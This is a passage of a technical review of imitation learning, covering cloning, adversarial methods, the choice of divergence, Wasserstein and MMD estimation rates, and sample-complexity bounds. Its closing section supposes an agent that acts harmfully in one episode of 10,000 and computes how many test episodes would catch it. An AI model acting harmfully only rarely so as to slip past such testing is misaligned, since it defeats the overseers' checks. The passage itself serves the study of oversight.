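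Sohm and colleagues then trained clones on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of play by a simulated expert. With more data, the clones got better at predicting the expert's actions in recorded states, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Their results in games did not improve, staying about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert's. Anyone testing only action prediction would have seen steady progress. The researchers think compounding errors are the likely cause, though they have not separated these from the effect of playing against an opponent.

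GAIL, which should avoid this problem, also played badly. It drifted to the centre of the board and waited, and it put its own peg in its goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for the clone trained on human play. Sohm and colleagues found that the discriminator had learned a sensible rule, that an expert stays close to the ball. But its output moved only between 0.50 and 0.52 as they varied the distance to the ball, so the learner got almost no reward for getting closer. They do not draw a general conclusion about GAIL from this, because their learner could move its peg five times as fast as the expert and nearly always did, so the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone.

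## Which distance to match

GAIL trains its learner to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's occupancy and the expert's, but a designer could choose any distance that is zero only when the two occupancies are equal. If the learner can copy the expert perfectly, all such distances lead to the same policy. In practice, the learner's network may be too simple, the demonstrations too few, or its body different from the expert's, and the distance then determines which imperfect copy training produces.

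### Two ways around an obstacle

A racing driver avoids an obstacle on the track by steering left on half the laps and right on the rest. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner whose policy can only be a single steering angle with some random variation around it. Such a policy cannot copy the driver. Behavioural cloning averages the two angles, which steers the car into the obstacle. Each route is a mode of the expert's behaviour, and averaging modes can produce an action the expert never takes.

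The direction of the KL divergence affects which behaviour the learner ends up with. Forward KL, from expert to learner, is infinite if the learner never does something that the expert does, but it has no separate penalty for doing things the expert never does. A learner that minimises it spreads out to cover both routes and whatever lies between them. Reverse KL, from learner to expert, is infinite if the learner does anything the expert never does, but can stay finite when the learner leaves out some of what the expert does. A learner that minimises it therefore tends to pick one route and stay on it.

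Ke and colleagues tested this on a problem small enough to solve exactly. It has one state and three actions, and the expert chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability and never chooses *c*. The learner can always choose *a*, always choose *b*, or use a mixture that picks *a* and *b* with probability $\epsilon$ each and *c* the rest of the time. If *c* means hitting the obstacle and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the mixture crashes 40% of the time. Its distances from the expert are nevertheless often the smaller ones:

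| Distance from the expert | Always *a* | Mixture | Smaller for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.51 | Mixture |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite | Always *a* |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.16 | Mixture |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.40 | Mixture |

Under Jensen–Shannon, the mixture is closer to the expert unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.25, where the mixture crashes more than half the time. In a second test, on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square, the expert went round either side. Ke and colleagues listed every available policy and computed its exact distance from the expert. The best policy by reverse KL kept to one side, while the best by forward KL and by Jensen–Shannon blended the two routes. Policies they trained step by step, rather than chose from the list, showed the same pattern.

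Ke and colleagues' larger experiments are weaker evidence. They compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robots, and reverse KL reached higher returns on three and similar returns on the others. But each expert, trained by reinforcement learning, had only one way of moving, so there were no modes to average. Both learners also got stuck so often that Ke and colleagues added some of the true reward to their training, with a weight of 0.2, although an imitation learner is not supposed to have the true reward.

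Reverse KL is the safer choice only if learning one route is as good as learning two. It would be a poor choice for a learner that has to reproduce the whole range of what people do, because it penalizes the learner only slightly for leaving out half of that range.

### Matching states as well as actions

Cloning differs from the adversarial methods in two ways, and either could explain why it did so badly in Ho and Ermon's tests. It matches the expert's actions without matching the states visited, and it minimises forward KL between the two policies' action probabilities. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) separated these explanations using two learners that both match state-action occupancy. AIRL, an existing method, minimises reverse KL by the paper's analysis, and FAIRL, the paper's own variant, minimises forward KL.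 If the direction of the KL were why cloning failed, FAIRL should fail too.

They trained experts on four simulated bodies and gave the learners 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step of each. The table lists the average return for each number of demonstrations, in that order. DAgger, which can query the expert during training, used 32 demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) | DAgger |
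|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62, 641, 872 | 8043, 8132, 8347 | 7924, 8275, 8302 | 8418 |
| Ant | 82, 258, 147 | 6024, 5811, 5984 | 6607, 6267, 6365 | 6978 |
| Walker | 1804, 656, 726 | 3979, 4499, 4433 | 4297, 4824, 4807 | 4874 |
| Hopper | 1435, 2543, 2253 | 3393, 3417, 3425 | 3379, 3429, 3428 | 3460 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL and far better than cloning at every number of demonstrations, so the direction of the KL does not explain why cloning did worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that FAIRL and AIRL did better because they match the expert's states. But both methods also practised in the simulator, and the clone did not, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from the objective and how much from practice. The experiment also doesn't address the racing driver's problem. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that testing whether picking one mode helps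 would require experts with several modes.

FAIRL's success is surprising given the reward it uses. Let $x$ be the expert's occupancy of a state divided by the learner's. AIRL's reward is $\ln x$ and FAIRL's is $-x\ln x$. In the two-room building, with A as the expert and B as the learner, $x$ is 1.8 in room L and 0.2 in room R. AIRL's rewards are 0.59 in L and −1.61 in R, which send the learner left, towards the expert's behaviour. FAIRL's are −1.06 in L and 0.32 in R, which send it right, away from the expert's behaviour. Both agents spend 0.1 of their discounted time in the start state, so $x$ is 1 there and both rewards are zero. The learner spends 0.45 in each room, so FAIRL's average reward is 0.45 × (−1.06) + 0.45 × 0.32 = −0.33, which equals minus the forward KL. But the learner improves its policy while each room's reward stays fixed, so going right more often raises its average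 reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the reward severely punishes visits to places where the expert spends more time than the learner. They think the learner covers the expert's distribution from the outside inwards.

### Carrying the learner's visits to the expert's

None of these divergences depends on how far apart two states are. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, minimise the Wasserstein-1 distance between state-action distributions instead, so that a near miss costs less than a wide one. Their method, PWIL, needs no discriminator. It does need a reward at every step, whereas the cheapest plan for carrying the learner's visits to the expert's depends on the whole run. PWIL therefore builds a plan greedily as the run goes on:

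1. Give each of the $D$ recorded expert state-action pairs room for $1/D$ of the mass, and each of the learner's $T$ steps a mass of $1/T$.
2. After each step, carry the step's mass to the nearest expert pair that still has room.
3. If that pair fills up, remove it and carry what is left to the next nearest, until all the step's mass has a place.
4. Multiply each bit of mass by the distance it travelled, and add these up to get the step's cost $c$. Pay the learner a reward that shrinks exponentially as $c$ grows.
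5. Empty all the expert pairs before the next run.

The greedy plan does not always find the lowest cost. In an example with three visits on a line, it matches the learner's second visit to an expert state that would have been better saved for the third, so the total cost is 7 instead of 5. The greedy cost is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, and Dadashi and colleagues found that the two were close in their experiments. When they let every expert pair take unlimited mass, so that a learner could stay near a few expert states and ignore the rest, returns fell considerably on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah.

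PWIL's best-known result is on Humanoid, the simulated body with 17 controls. It learned from every 20th step of a single demonstration and reached an average return above 7,000, at which the body runs. Earlier work had treated the task as solved at 5,000, which the body can reach by standing. Ho and Ermon had used at least 80 demonstrations and 75 million simulator steps, whereas PWIL used 2.5 million steps. Some of that reduction comes from a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience. But DAC, a version of GAIL that also reuses experience, did poorly on Humanoid even after an exhaustive search for good settings. On the other five tasks, PWIL's final return was higher than DAC's on three, similar on Walker and lower on Reacher.

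Dadashi and colleagues also propose using the Wasserstein distance to score agents when no reward function is available. They computed the true distance from the expert throughout training, and it fell as both PWIL and DAC improved. PWIL ended closer to the expert than DAC on four tasks, about as close on HalfCheetah and farther away on Reacher. Training on a distance gives a learner an advantage when that distance is also the score. Still, the distance and the return did not rank the two methods in opposite orders on any of the six tasks, which is some reason to trust the distance when the return is unavailable.

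### The ground metric

The plan, the reward and the score all depend on the ground metric, the distance between one state-action pair and another. PWIL uses straight-line distance after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the expert's recordings. Without that division, a coordinate with large numbers outweighs the others merely because of its units. When Dadashi and colleagues left the division out, returns fell considerably on every task except Hopper.

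In *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) ran an existing Wasserstein method, Optimal Transport Reward, on standard simulated robots with two ground metrics, straight-line distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two state vectors. Changing the metric changed the results substantially. They also point out that most Wasserstein methods are restricted to straight-line distance. Those methods train a network to find the function whose average value differs most between the two occupancy distributions, and the restriction comes from penalising the function's gradient to keep it smooth.

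PW-DICE learns without any practice, using recordings of the expert's states without the actions and a larger collection of other agents' recordings that includes actions. Its ground metric is the sum of two parts. The first compares how often the expert and the other agents visit a state. The second is the distance between two states after a neural network has rearranged them so that states are close together if the recordings show one leading to the other. In tests that varied only the metric, the full metric did best, and combining the visit comparison with cosine distance also worked well. Straight-line distance and every other single-part metric failed.

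In another test, Yan and colleagues multiplied every state by a random matrix before training. This changed the numbers describing the robots, but not the robots or their movements. PW-DICE generally performed better than SMODICE, which minimises an f-divergence. Unlike a fixed metric, a learned metric such as PW-DICE's can partly compensate for a poor description of the state.

Yan and colleagues tested PW-DICE in random environments with 20 states, where it had lower regret than two methods based on f-divergences. For this test, they set the distance between any two different states to 1, which makes Wasserstein-1 identical to total variation. The lower regret therefore did not come from information about which states are near each other.

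Learned metrics are still used, as in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026). A network turns each state into a list of numbers, and the method scores the learner by the logarithm of the straight-line distance from its states to the nearest expert states. This score estimates a cross-entropy, which, like reverse KL, only lightly penalizes the learner for leaving out part of what the expert does.

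### A kernel instead of a discriminator

MMD also avoids training a discriminator. *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018) defines the reward for a state-action pair as its average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's own recent pairs, using the kernel to measure similarity. This formula gives the best reward in the kernel's class directly, whereas GAIL's discriminator only approaches its optimum through training. In the building, A and B spend equal time in the start state, so it cancels out. In L and R, the expert A has occupancies of 0.81 and 0.09, and the learner B has 0.45 in each. If the similarity between the rooms is $\kappa$, the reward in L is $(0.81+0.09\kappa)-(0.45+0.45\kappa) = 0.36(1-\kappa)$, and the reward in R is $-0.36(1-\kappa)$. These rewards have the correct sign for any $\kappa$ below 1, but they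 shrink toward zero as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

The kernel also determines what the learner has to match. The linear kernel implicit in Abbeel and Ng's method matches only averages, and a polynomial kernel of degree $d$ matches moments up to the $d$th. A Gaussian kernel can match the whole distribution, but it requires choosing a width, the distance at which two pairs stop counting as similar. Kim and Park added two Gaussian kernels. They set the first width from typical distances among the expert's pairs and those of the untrained learner, and the second from distances among the expert's pairs alone. The first kernel can guide a learner that is still far from the expert, and the second can detect finer differences once the learner is close.

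Kim and Park used the nine tasks, networks and settings from Ho and Ermon's tests. GAIL did noticeably worse on Reacher, Walker and Ant when demonstrations were scarce, but the MMD learner did not, and it outperformed GAIL by up to 41%. It also needed fewer rounds of practice on most tasks. GAIL's results depended on how fast its discriminator learned, a setting that the MMD learner does not have. Kim and Park add that the MMD itself shows how well training is going, while GAIL's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is of little use for this. They expect the MMD learner to have trouble with images, because MMD gets worse at detecting differences as the number of dimensions grows.

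*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compares several methods using the same code and tuning budget, on another simulator's versions of four of these tasks. The table shows average returns for five of the methods.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | FAIRL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 629 | 421 | 270 | 499 | 591 |
| HalfCheetah | 509 | −863 | 24 | −1411 | 226 |
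| Hopper | 1006 | 13 | 445 | 497 | 1193 |
| Walker | 220 | 281 | 322 | 519 | 645 |

The MMD learner was the best of the newer methods, although cloning beat it on Ant and HalfCheetah. It compares every learner pair with every expert pair, which took more than 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as any other method used.

These differences are hard to attribute to the divergences. GAIL and AIRL used the same reward formula in this study and differed only in the form of the discriminator, yet their returns on Hopper were 13 and 445. Arulkumaran and Lillrank also made the part of the MMD reward that measures similarity to the learner's own pairs optional, and tuning removed it in half of the tasks. Without that part, the learner only seeks out pairs that resemble the expert's and no longer minimises MMD. Their reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak. On Walker, its return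 was 536 with the true reward, about half the demonstrator's 1,107, so no distance could have produced a good copy.

### Half a million agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues at Google ran by far the largest test. They wrote one adjustable program that covers most adversarial methods, drew settings at random for more than 50 design choices, and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. One of the choices was the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. If all runs have the same length, each formula corresponds to minimising a different divergence.

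The choice of divergence made some difference. FAIRL's forward KL did much worse than the others in the first round, so Orsini and colleagues dropped it from the main experiment. They suspect the problem was the exponential term in its reward, which can become enormous. AIRL's reverse KL did best with demonstrations from another program, and GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence did best with human demonstrations.

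Other choices often mattered more, such as whether to rescale the observations so that every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Depending on the task, rescaling could greatly improve or greatly damage the results, and its effect was often much larger than that of changing the reward formula. Rescaling changes how easily the networks learn, including the discriminator meant to estimate the divergence. It doesn't change the true value of an f-divergence, because it transforms both distributions in the same way and preserves the ratios between them.

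Some of GAIL's apparent success came from its reward formula rather than from imitation. Its usual reward is always positive, so a learner gets more reward by making the run last longer, and on tasks such as walking, longer runs are also better. In tasks where runs could end early, this formula did much better than the others, but its advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues corrected for the length of the run.

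The result for human demonstrations conflicts with Ke and colleagues' advice to use reverse KL, which they gave with human demonstrations especially in mind. In the two tasks with human data, opening a door and hammering a nail, people could stop when they thought they had finished, but the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Reverse KL puts an infinite penalty on any state the person never visited, while Jensen–Shannon never exceeds $\ln 2$. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helped, but they say that two tasks are too few for a general conclusion.

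Other studies do not agree on a ranking either. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) found that their forward-KL learner did much better on Ant than the existing methods they tested, one of which used reverse KL. They also dispute that AIRL minimises reverse KL between state distributions. The evidence for mode-averaging is good, since the effect follows from the definitions and shows up in exact calculations. But on the standard robot tasks, where experts have one way of moving, I would not expect the name of the divergence to predict which learner does best.

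### Which differences count

Suppose the racing driver's designer uses Wasserstein-1 and measures distance by steering angle, with *a* and *b* two units apart and the crash, *c*, halfway between them. A policy that always chooses *a* is then at distance 1 from the expert, while the mixture that crashes 40% of the time is at distance 0.4. The mixture is closer because steering straight ahead is close to both safe routes. To make the safe policy closer, the designer would have to place *c* more than 2.5 units from each route, and the only reason to do that is that crashing is bad. This is the kind of judgement that a reward function contains, and occupancy matching was supposed to make it unnecessary.

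MMD has the same problem with the kernel, since its width determines whether a narrow miss counts as similar to a collision. Learning the measure from data still involves this judgement but makes it harder to see. The metric in PW-DICE puts states close together if one leads to the other, so the last moment before a fall is close to the fall itself. Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues, in *Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning*, train the kernel because a distance may not always give the learner a useful signal, but the training then determines which differences are amplified. With a discriminator, nobody deliberately chooses which differences matter. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that discriminators working from camera images learn to recognise the expert by visual features irrelevant to the task, so the learner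 gets little useful reward for doing the task well. To address this, they constrain the discriminator during training.

An exact f-divergence needs no metric or kernel, but the designer still has to decide what to include in the state and whether adding behaviour the expert never shows is worse than omitting behaviour the expert does show. Ke and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for hitting obstacles if the designer knows that the expert avoids them.

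Choosing a distance may be much easier than designing a reward. PWIL used the same rule for its metric and the same two reward settings on all six robots, and it learned to run, hop and walk because the demonstrations supplied the information about each task. A reward function would have needed separate thought for each one. When no simple metric is available, people can sometimes learn one without deciding which states are good. Dadashi and colleagues did this for a robot hand, using videos of 25 human demonstrations. They trained a network to align corresponding moments in different videos and used distances in its output as the ground metric. The hand learned to open a door consistently.

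Ni and colleagues go further and let a designer specify the target distribution without expert demonstrations. In a safety-critical task, they argue, it may be easier to say that an expert never visits certain unsafe states than to adjust the penalty for visiting them. A designer can also ask for equal time in every state to make an agent explore, or for time concentrated around a goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried this with a simulated arm, using points and lines in space generated by a short script instead of demonstrations. The arm learned to trace a wave around an imaginary cylinder. It also learned to push an object, but far less well than an arm trained by reinforcement learning with the reward written for that task.

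With reverse KL, such a target distribution is a reward function in another form. If $q(s)$ is the share of time that the designer wants the agent to spend in state $s$, then

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,q) = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\ln q(s) + H(\mu_\pi),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the agent spreads its time over more states. Minimising the divergence is the same as earning a reward of $\ln q(s)$ in each state, plus a bonus for variety. Halving the time the designer wants in a state lowers its reward by 0.69, and asking for no time there makes the reward minus infinity. The designer has still said how good every state is, but in shares of time, which anyone can compare with a recording of what the agent did.

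## How many observations each comparison needs

A recording contains only a sample of what an agent does, so the distance between two recordings is partly due to chance. Even two recordings of the same agent would differ a little, so the distance between them would be above zero. This error shrinks with more data, at a rate that depends on the distance used. The amount of data also limits how well a learner can imitate an expert, and affects whether a tester will notice something that an agent does very rarely.

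### Estimating a distance from recorded states

The simplest way to estimate a distance is to record $n$ states from each agent and treat the two samples as the full occupancy distributions. Assume for now that the recorded states are independent.

The error in MMD then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, because MMD compares average features and the error in an average of bounded features falls at this rate. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that the rate does not depend on how many numbers describe each state. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, prove that on almost any kind of state space, no estimator of MMD has a faster rate. The standard estimate compares every pair of states, so its computing time grows in proportion to $n^2$, but Gretton and colleagues give approximations that take time proportional to $n$.

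Wasserstein-1 needs far more data when many numbers describe the state. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) explains that for continuous distributions in $d$ dimensions, the Wasserstein-1 error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 2, because the samples have to fill the space. Mass anywhere in the true distribution must travel at least as far as the nearest sample, and halving the typical gap between samples takes $2^d$ times as many of them. In one or two dimensions, sampling noise matters more than these gaps, and the rate is about the same as for MMD.

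Eleven numbers describe the state of Hopper, the one-legged robot in the imitation tests. The table shows how many times more data it takes to reduce the error.

| Distance | Error shrinks as | To halve the error | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, any dimension | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 | 100 |
| Wasserstein-1, 3 dimensions | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 | 1,000 |
| Wasserstein-1, 11 dimensions | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 | 100 billion |

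In 11 dimensions, going from 1,000 recorded states to a million would not quite halve the Wasserstein error.

Wasserstein-1 takes far more data to estimate than MMD because it covers a larger class of rewards. In 11 dimensions, a reward in its class can be high near every state in one recording and low near every state in another, even if both recordings are of the same agent. The rewards in MMD's class are smoother, so they cannot fit individual samples as closely.

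An estimate based on 11 dimensions may be too pessimistic for a hopping robot, which repeats much the same cycle of movements. Weed and Bach prove that the rate at which the error falls with more data depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which is lower if the states lie on a curve or surface. If the states lie on a three-dimensional surface, halving the error would take only 8 times the data. They also show that the error can fall quickly at first and slowly later. If the robot's states lie near a curve but small random movements spread them in all 11 dimensions, the slow rate matters only once the error is about as small as those movements. Statistical tests based on the Wasserstein distance adapt to low-dimensional distributions in the same way, according to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026).

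Smoothing the distance also reduces the error, but it saves data only if a heavily smoothed distance is good enough. The Sinkhorn divergence penalises transport plans that send each bit of mass to a single destination, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018) shows that the error then falls as $1/\sqrt n$, as it does for MMD. But the bound in *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) multiplies this rate by a constant that grows roughly as $1/\lambda^5$ in 11 dimensions. Halving $\lambda$ to get closer to the true Wasserstein distance makes the constant about 32 times as large, and offsetting that increase would take about 1,000 times as much data.

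KL and chi-squared can't be estimated by comparing samples directly, because two samples from continuous distributions almost never share a point, and both divergences then come out infinite even if the agents are identical. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a textbook, notes that other f-divergences have similar problems. Researchers therefore train a discriminator or a similar network to estimate the ratio between the two distributions. *Non-Asymptotic Performance Guarantees for Neural Estimation of f-Divergences* (2021) proves error bounds for such estimates, but its bound for KL requires the logarithm of this ratio to belong to a restricted class of functions. For some distributions with thin tails, the error in KL falls as $n^{-1/3}$ in any dimension, according to *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021).

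The chi-squared divergence can be infinite even when the distributions overlap completely. Between two Gaussian distributions, it is finite only if the first has less than twice the variance of the second. If two robots' positions vary around the same point, with a standard deviation of 1.5 centimetres for the first and 1 centimetre for the second, the KL divergence from the first to the second is only 0.22, but the chi-squared divergence is infinite, however much data is collected.

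A discriminator also introduces its own errors. If it is flexible enough to memorise every recorded state, it can perfectly separate two recordings of the same agent. If it is too simple, it misses real differences. In the extreme case, described by Xu, Li and Yu (2020) in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, discriminators that can only output constants put every pair of agents at distance zero.

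MMD's advantage in high dimensions is smaller than its error rate suggests. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, distinguish estimating MMD from testing whether it is zero. A small estimation error is of little use if the MMD is even smaller. For example, two Gaussian distributions with centres 1 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction have the same total variation distance in any number of dimensions. But with a Gaussian kernel whose width equals the typical distance between samples, the MMD between them is 0.41 in one dimension, 0.16 in 11 and 0.05 in 100. Reddi and colleagues show that in fair comparisons, where extra dimensions do not make the distributions easier to tell apart, the chance that an MMD test detects a real difference falls polynomially as the dimension grows.

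Recorded states are not independent either, because each one depends on the state before it. In the two-room building, an agent chooses a door once and then stays in the same room. Recording agent A for 100 runs of 1,000 steps gives 100,000 states but only 100 choices of door. The estimated share of time in room L then has a standard error of 0.03, whereas 100,000 independent states would give 0.001. Longer runs wouldn't reduce this error, but they would if the agent moved around enough for its early states to stop mattering. *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (Boissard and Le Gouic, 2011) derives Wasserstein rates for the states along a single long run as well as for independent samples, and *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) extends its bounds to Markov chains.

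### How many demonstrations an imitator needs

Much of the theory of imitation concerns how the number of demonstrations must grow with the length of the task. Let each episode last $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

Suppose a clone has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and earns a reward of 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing from then on. On average it loses 4.9 of the possible reward over an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 over an episode of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because a mistake becomes more likely and there is more reward left to lose.

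Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this quadratic growth. They studied environments with a finite number of states $|S|$, where the expert's rule may change at every step. With $N$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert, a clone's return falls short of the expert's by at most about $|S|H^2/N$ on average, and they proved that no learner can guarantee a shortfall smaller by more than a constant factor. This is because the learner doesn't know what the expert would do, or where each action leads, in states the demonstrations miss. The limit holds even if the learner can question the expert during training.

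Knowing how the environment works helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case copies the expert in every recorded state and, in the other states, chooses actions that bring its distribution of visits close to the expert's. Its shortfall is at most about $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, an improvement by a factor of 10 when $H = 100$. They prove that no method can do better than $|S|H/N$ in the worst case, so there may still be room for improvement.

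Xu and colleagues compared cloning with GAIL in tasks that use a discount factor instead of a fixed length, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the effective length. Like the bounds of Bergerault and colleagues, theirs are quadratic in this length for cloning and linear for GAIL. But with $m$ recorded state-action pairs, the bound for cloning a deterministic expert shrinks as $1/m$, while the sampling error in GAIL's bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and all other constants are equal, cloning has the better bound with more than about 10,000 pairs.

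These are only upper limits on the loss, but Xu and colleagues' experiments fit them. Given three demonstrations on each of three simulated robots, cloning did worse than GAIL as the effective length increased, but it was competitive when given many demonstrations. GAIL's bound also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of functions that the discriminator can represent. A richer class of discriminators makes this requirement easier to meet but increases the sampling error. In the experiments, a moderate penalty on the discriminator's complexity worked better than a strong penalty or none.

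If the reward is known to be a weighted sum of $k$ features, the number of demonstrations needed no longer depends on the number of states. Xu and colleagues report that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching gets within $\epsilon$ of the expert's return with on the order of $k\log k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method reduces this by a factor of $k$, which would be 15 in Abbeel and Ng's highway test.

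Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised the case against cloning. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's. The learner picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is how most people train clones anyway. For a deterministic expert, the argument has three steps:

1. If the clone takes the same actions as the expert for a whole episode, it gets the same reward. The gap in return is therefore at most $R$, the range of the total reward, times the probability that the clone differs from the expert at least once in an episode.
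2. This probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole episodes. The squared Hellinger distance is an f-divergence that adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Choosing the most probable policy makes this squared distance at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ after $n$ demonstrations, except with probability $\delta$.

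With slightly adjusted constants, they arrive at

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Episode length does not appear in this bound, although it can affect $R$ or the number of policies. The older argument multiplied the average error per step by the episode length and the reward range. Foster and colleagues avoid the factor of episode length by counting an episode as wrong only once, however many mistakes it contains.

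Suppose a task has 20 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, and the only reward is 1 for succeeding at the end. If the expert uses the same rule at every step, there are $4^{20}$ possible policies, and about 2,500 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 0.1 of the expert's, with 95% confidence. If the rule can be different at every step, there are $4^{2000}$ possible policies, and the same guarantee takes about 222,000 demonstrations. This is why Foster and colleagues and Rajaraman and colleagues reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. When the rule can change at every step, the learner has 100 separate rules to learn, and the quadratic growth returns if every step also has a reward.

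Foster and colleagues' bounds imply the following increases in the number of demonstrations when the task doubles in length and the gap in total reward must stay the same.

| Learner and expert | Reward at every step | One reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step, deterministic expert | 4 times | 2 times |
| One rule for all steps, deterministic expert | 2 times | No increase |
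| One rule for all steps, random expert | 4 times | No increase |

A random expert is harder to copy because the recorded actions are noisy, so the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. Rajaraman and colleagues got close to $1/n$ for random experts, but only for the gap averaged over possible sets of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that with a single set of demonstrations, the gap can be of order $1/\sqrt n$ with probability at least one in eight.

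Foster and colleagues also found that questioning the expert during training has no general advantage when the same policy is used at every step. There are exceptions, such as a task in which the expert's answer in a state it never visits would immediately reveal the right policy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones did not get worse when episodes were made longer and the range of total reward was kept fixed. The clones did get worse on a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the expert needing a more complex policy to handle longer strings.

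These assumptions fail if the learner's network cannot represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where the best available policy is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the expert, but cloning picks a policy whose squared distance is of order $\epsilon^2 H$. No training objective that adds up the errors of individual steps can avoid a factor of $H$ in the worst case. An objective that compares whole episodes can avoid it, but the known method takes too much computation to be practical.

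Continuous actions cause a worse problem. A robot's clone almost never applies exactly the same force as the expert, so the probability that it differs at least once in an episode is 1, and Foster and colleagues' argument gives no guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system dampens disturbances by itself. The proof covers every way of learning a smooth, deterministic policy from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice. In the paper's simulation of such a system, applying no force eventually worked better than any learned policy.

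Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error grew less if the clone committed to several actions at a time. They also proved that ordinary cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. Exponential growth is a worst case, though. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions, and its error did not grow exponentially.

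In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), Sriraman, Liu and colleagues study an expert who takes a wrong action with some small probability at each step, and a learner that should do as well as the expert would without these errors. If the probability is 5%, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 contains no errors. They prove that the number of recorded demonstrations needed must grow exponentially with the length of the task, $H$ steps, once the error rate is above about $1/H$. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can question the same unreliable expert in the states the learner itself visits. They tested this with language models on school-level mathematics problems. Their method of questioning the teacher model did much better than cloning when they made the teacher more random, and about as well as cloning when the teacher was reliable.

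For adversarial methods such as GAIL, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a bound on the number of demonstrations that is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The matching bound for cloning uses the number of candidate policies instead. An adversarial learner may therefore need fewer demonstrations than cloning when the expert's goal is simple but its behaviour is complicated. How much interaction with the environment it needs depends on how complicated the environment is.

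### An act that happens once in 10,000 episodes

Suppose an agent behaves exactly like a trusted reference policy, except that in one episode out of 10,000 it does something harmful that the reference policy never does. The total variation distance between the two distributions over episodes is at most 0.0001, because the agent behaves like the reference policy in the other 99.99% of episodes. The difference in occupancy can be much smaller. If the harmful act takes one step out of 1,000 and the agent then continues as the reference policy would, only one step in ten million differs.

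The probability of seeing the act at least once in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-0.0001)^n$. To make this 95%, a tester has to run

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

episodes. If the act never occurs in these 30,000 episodes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once in 10,000.

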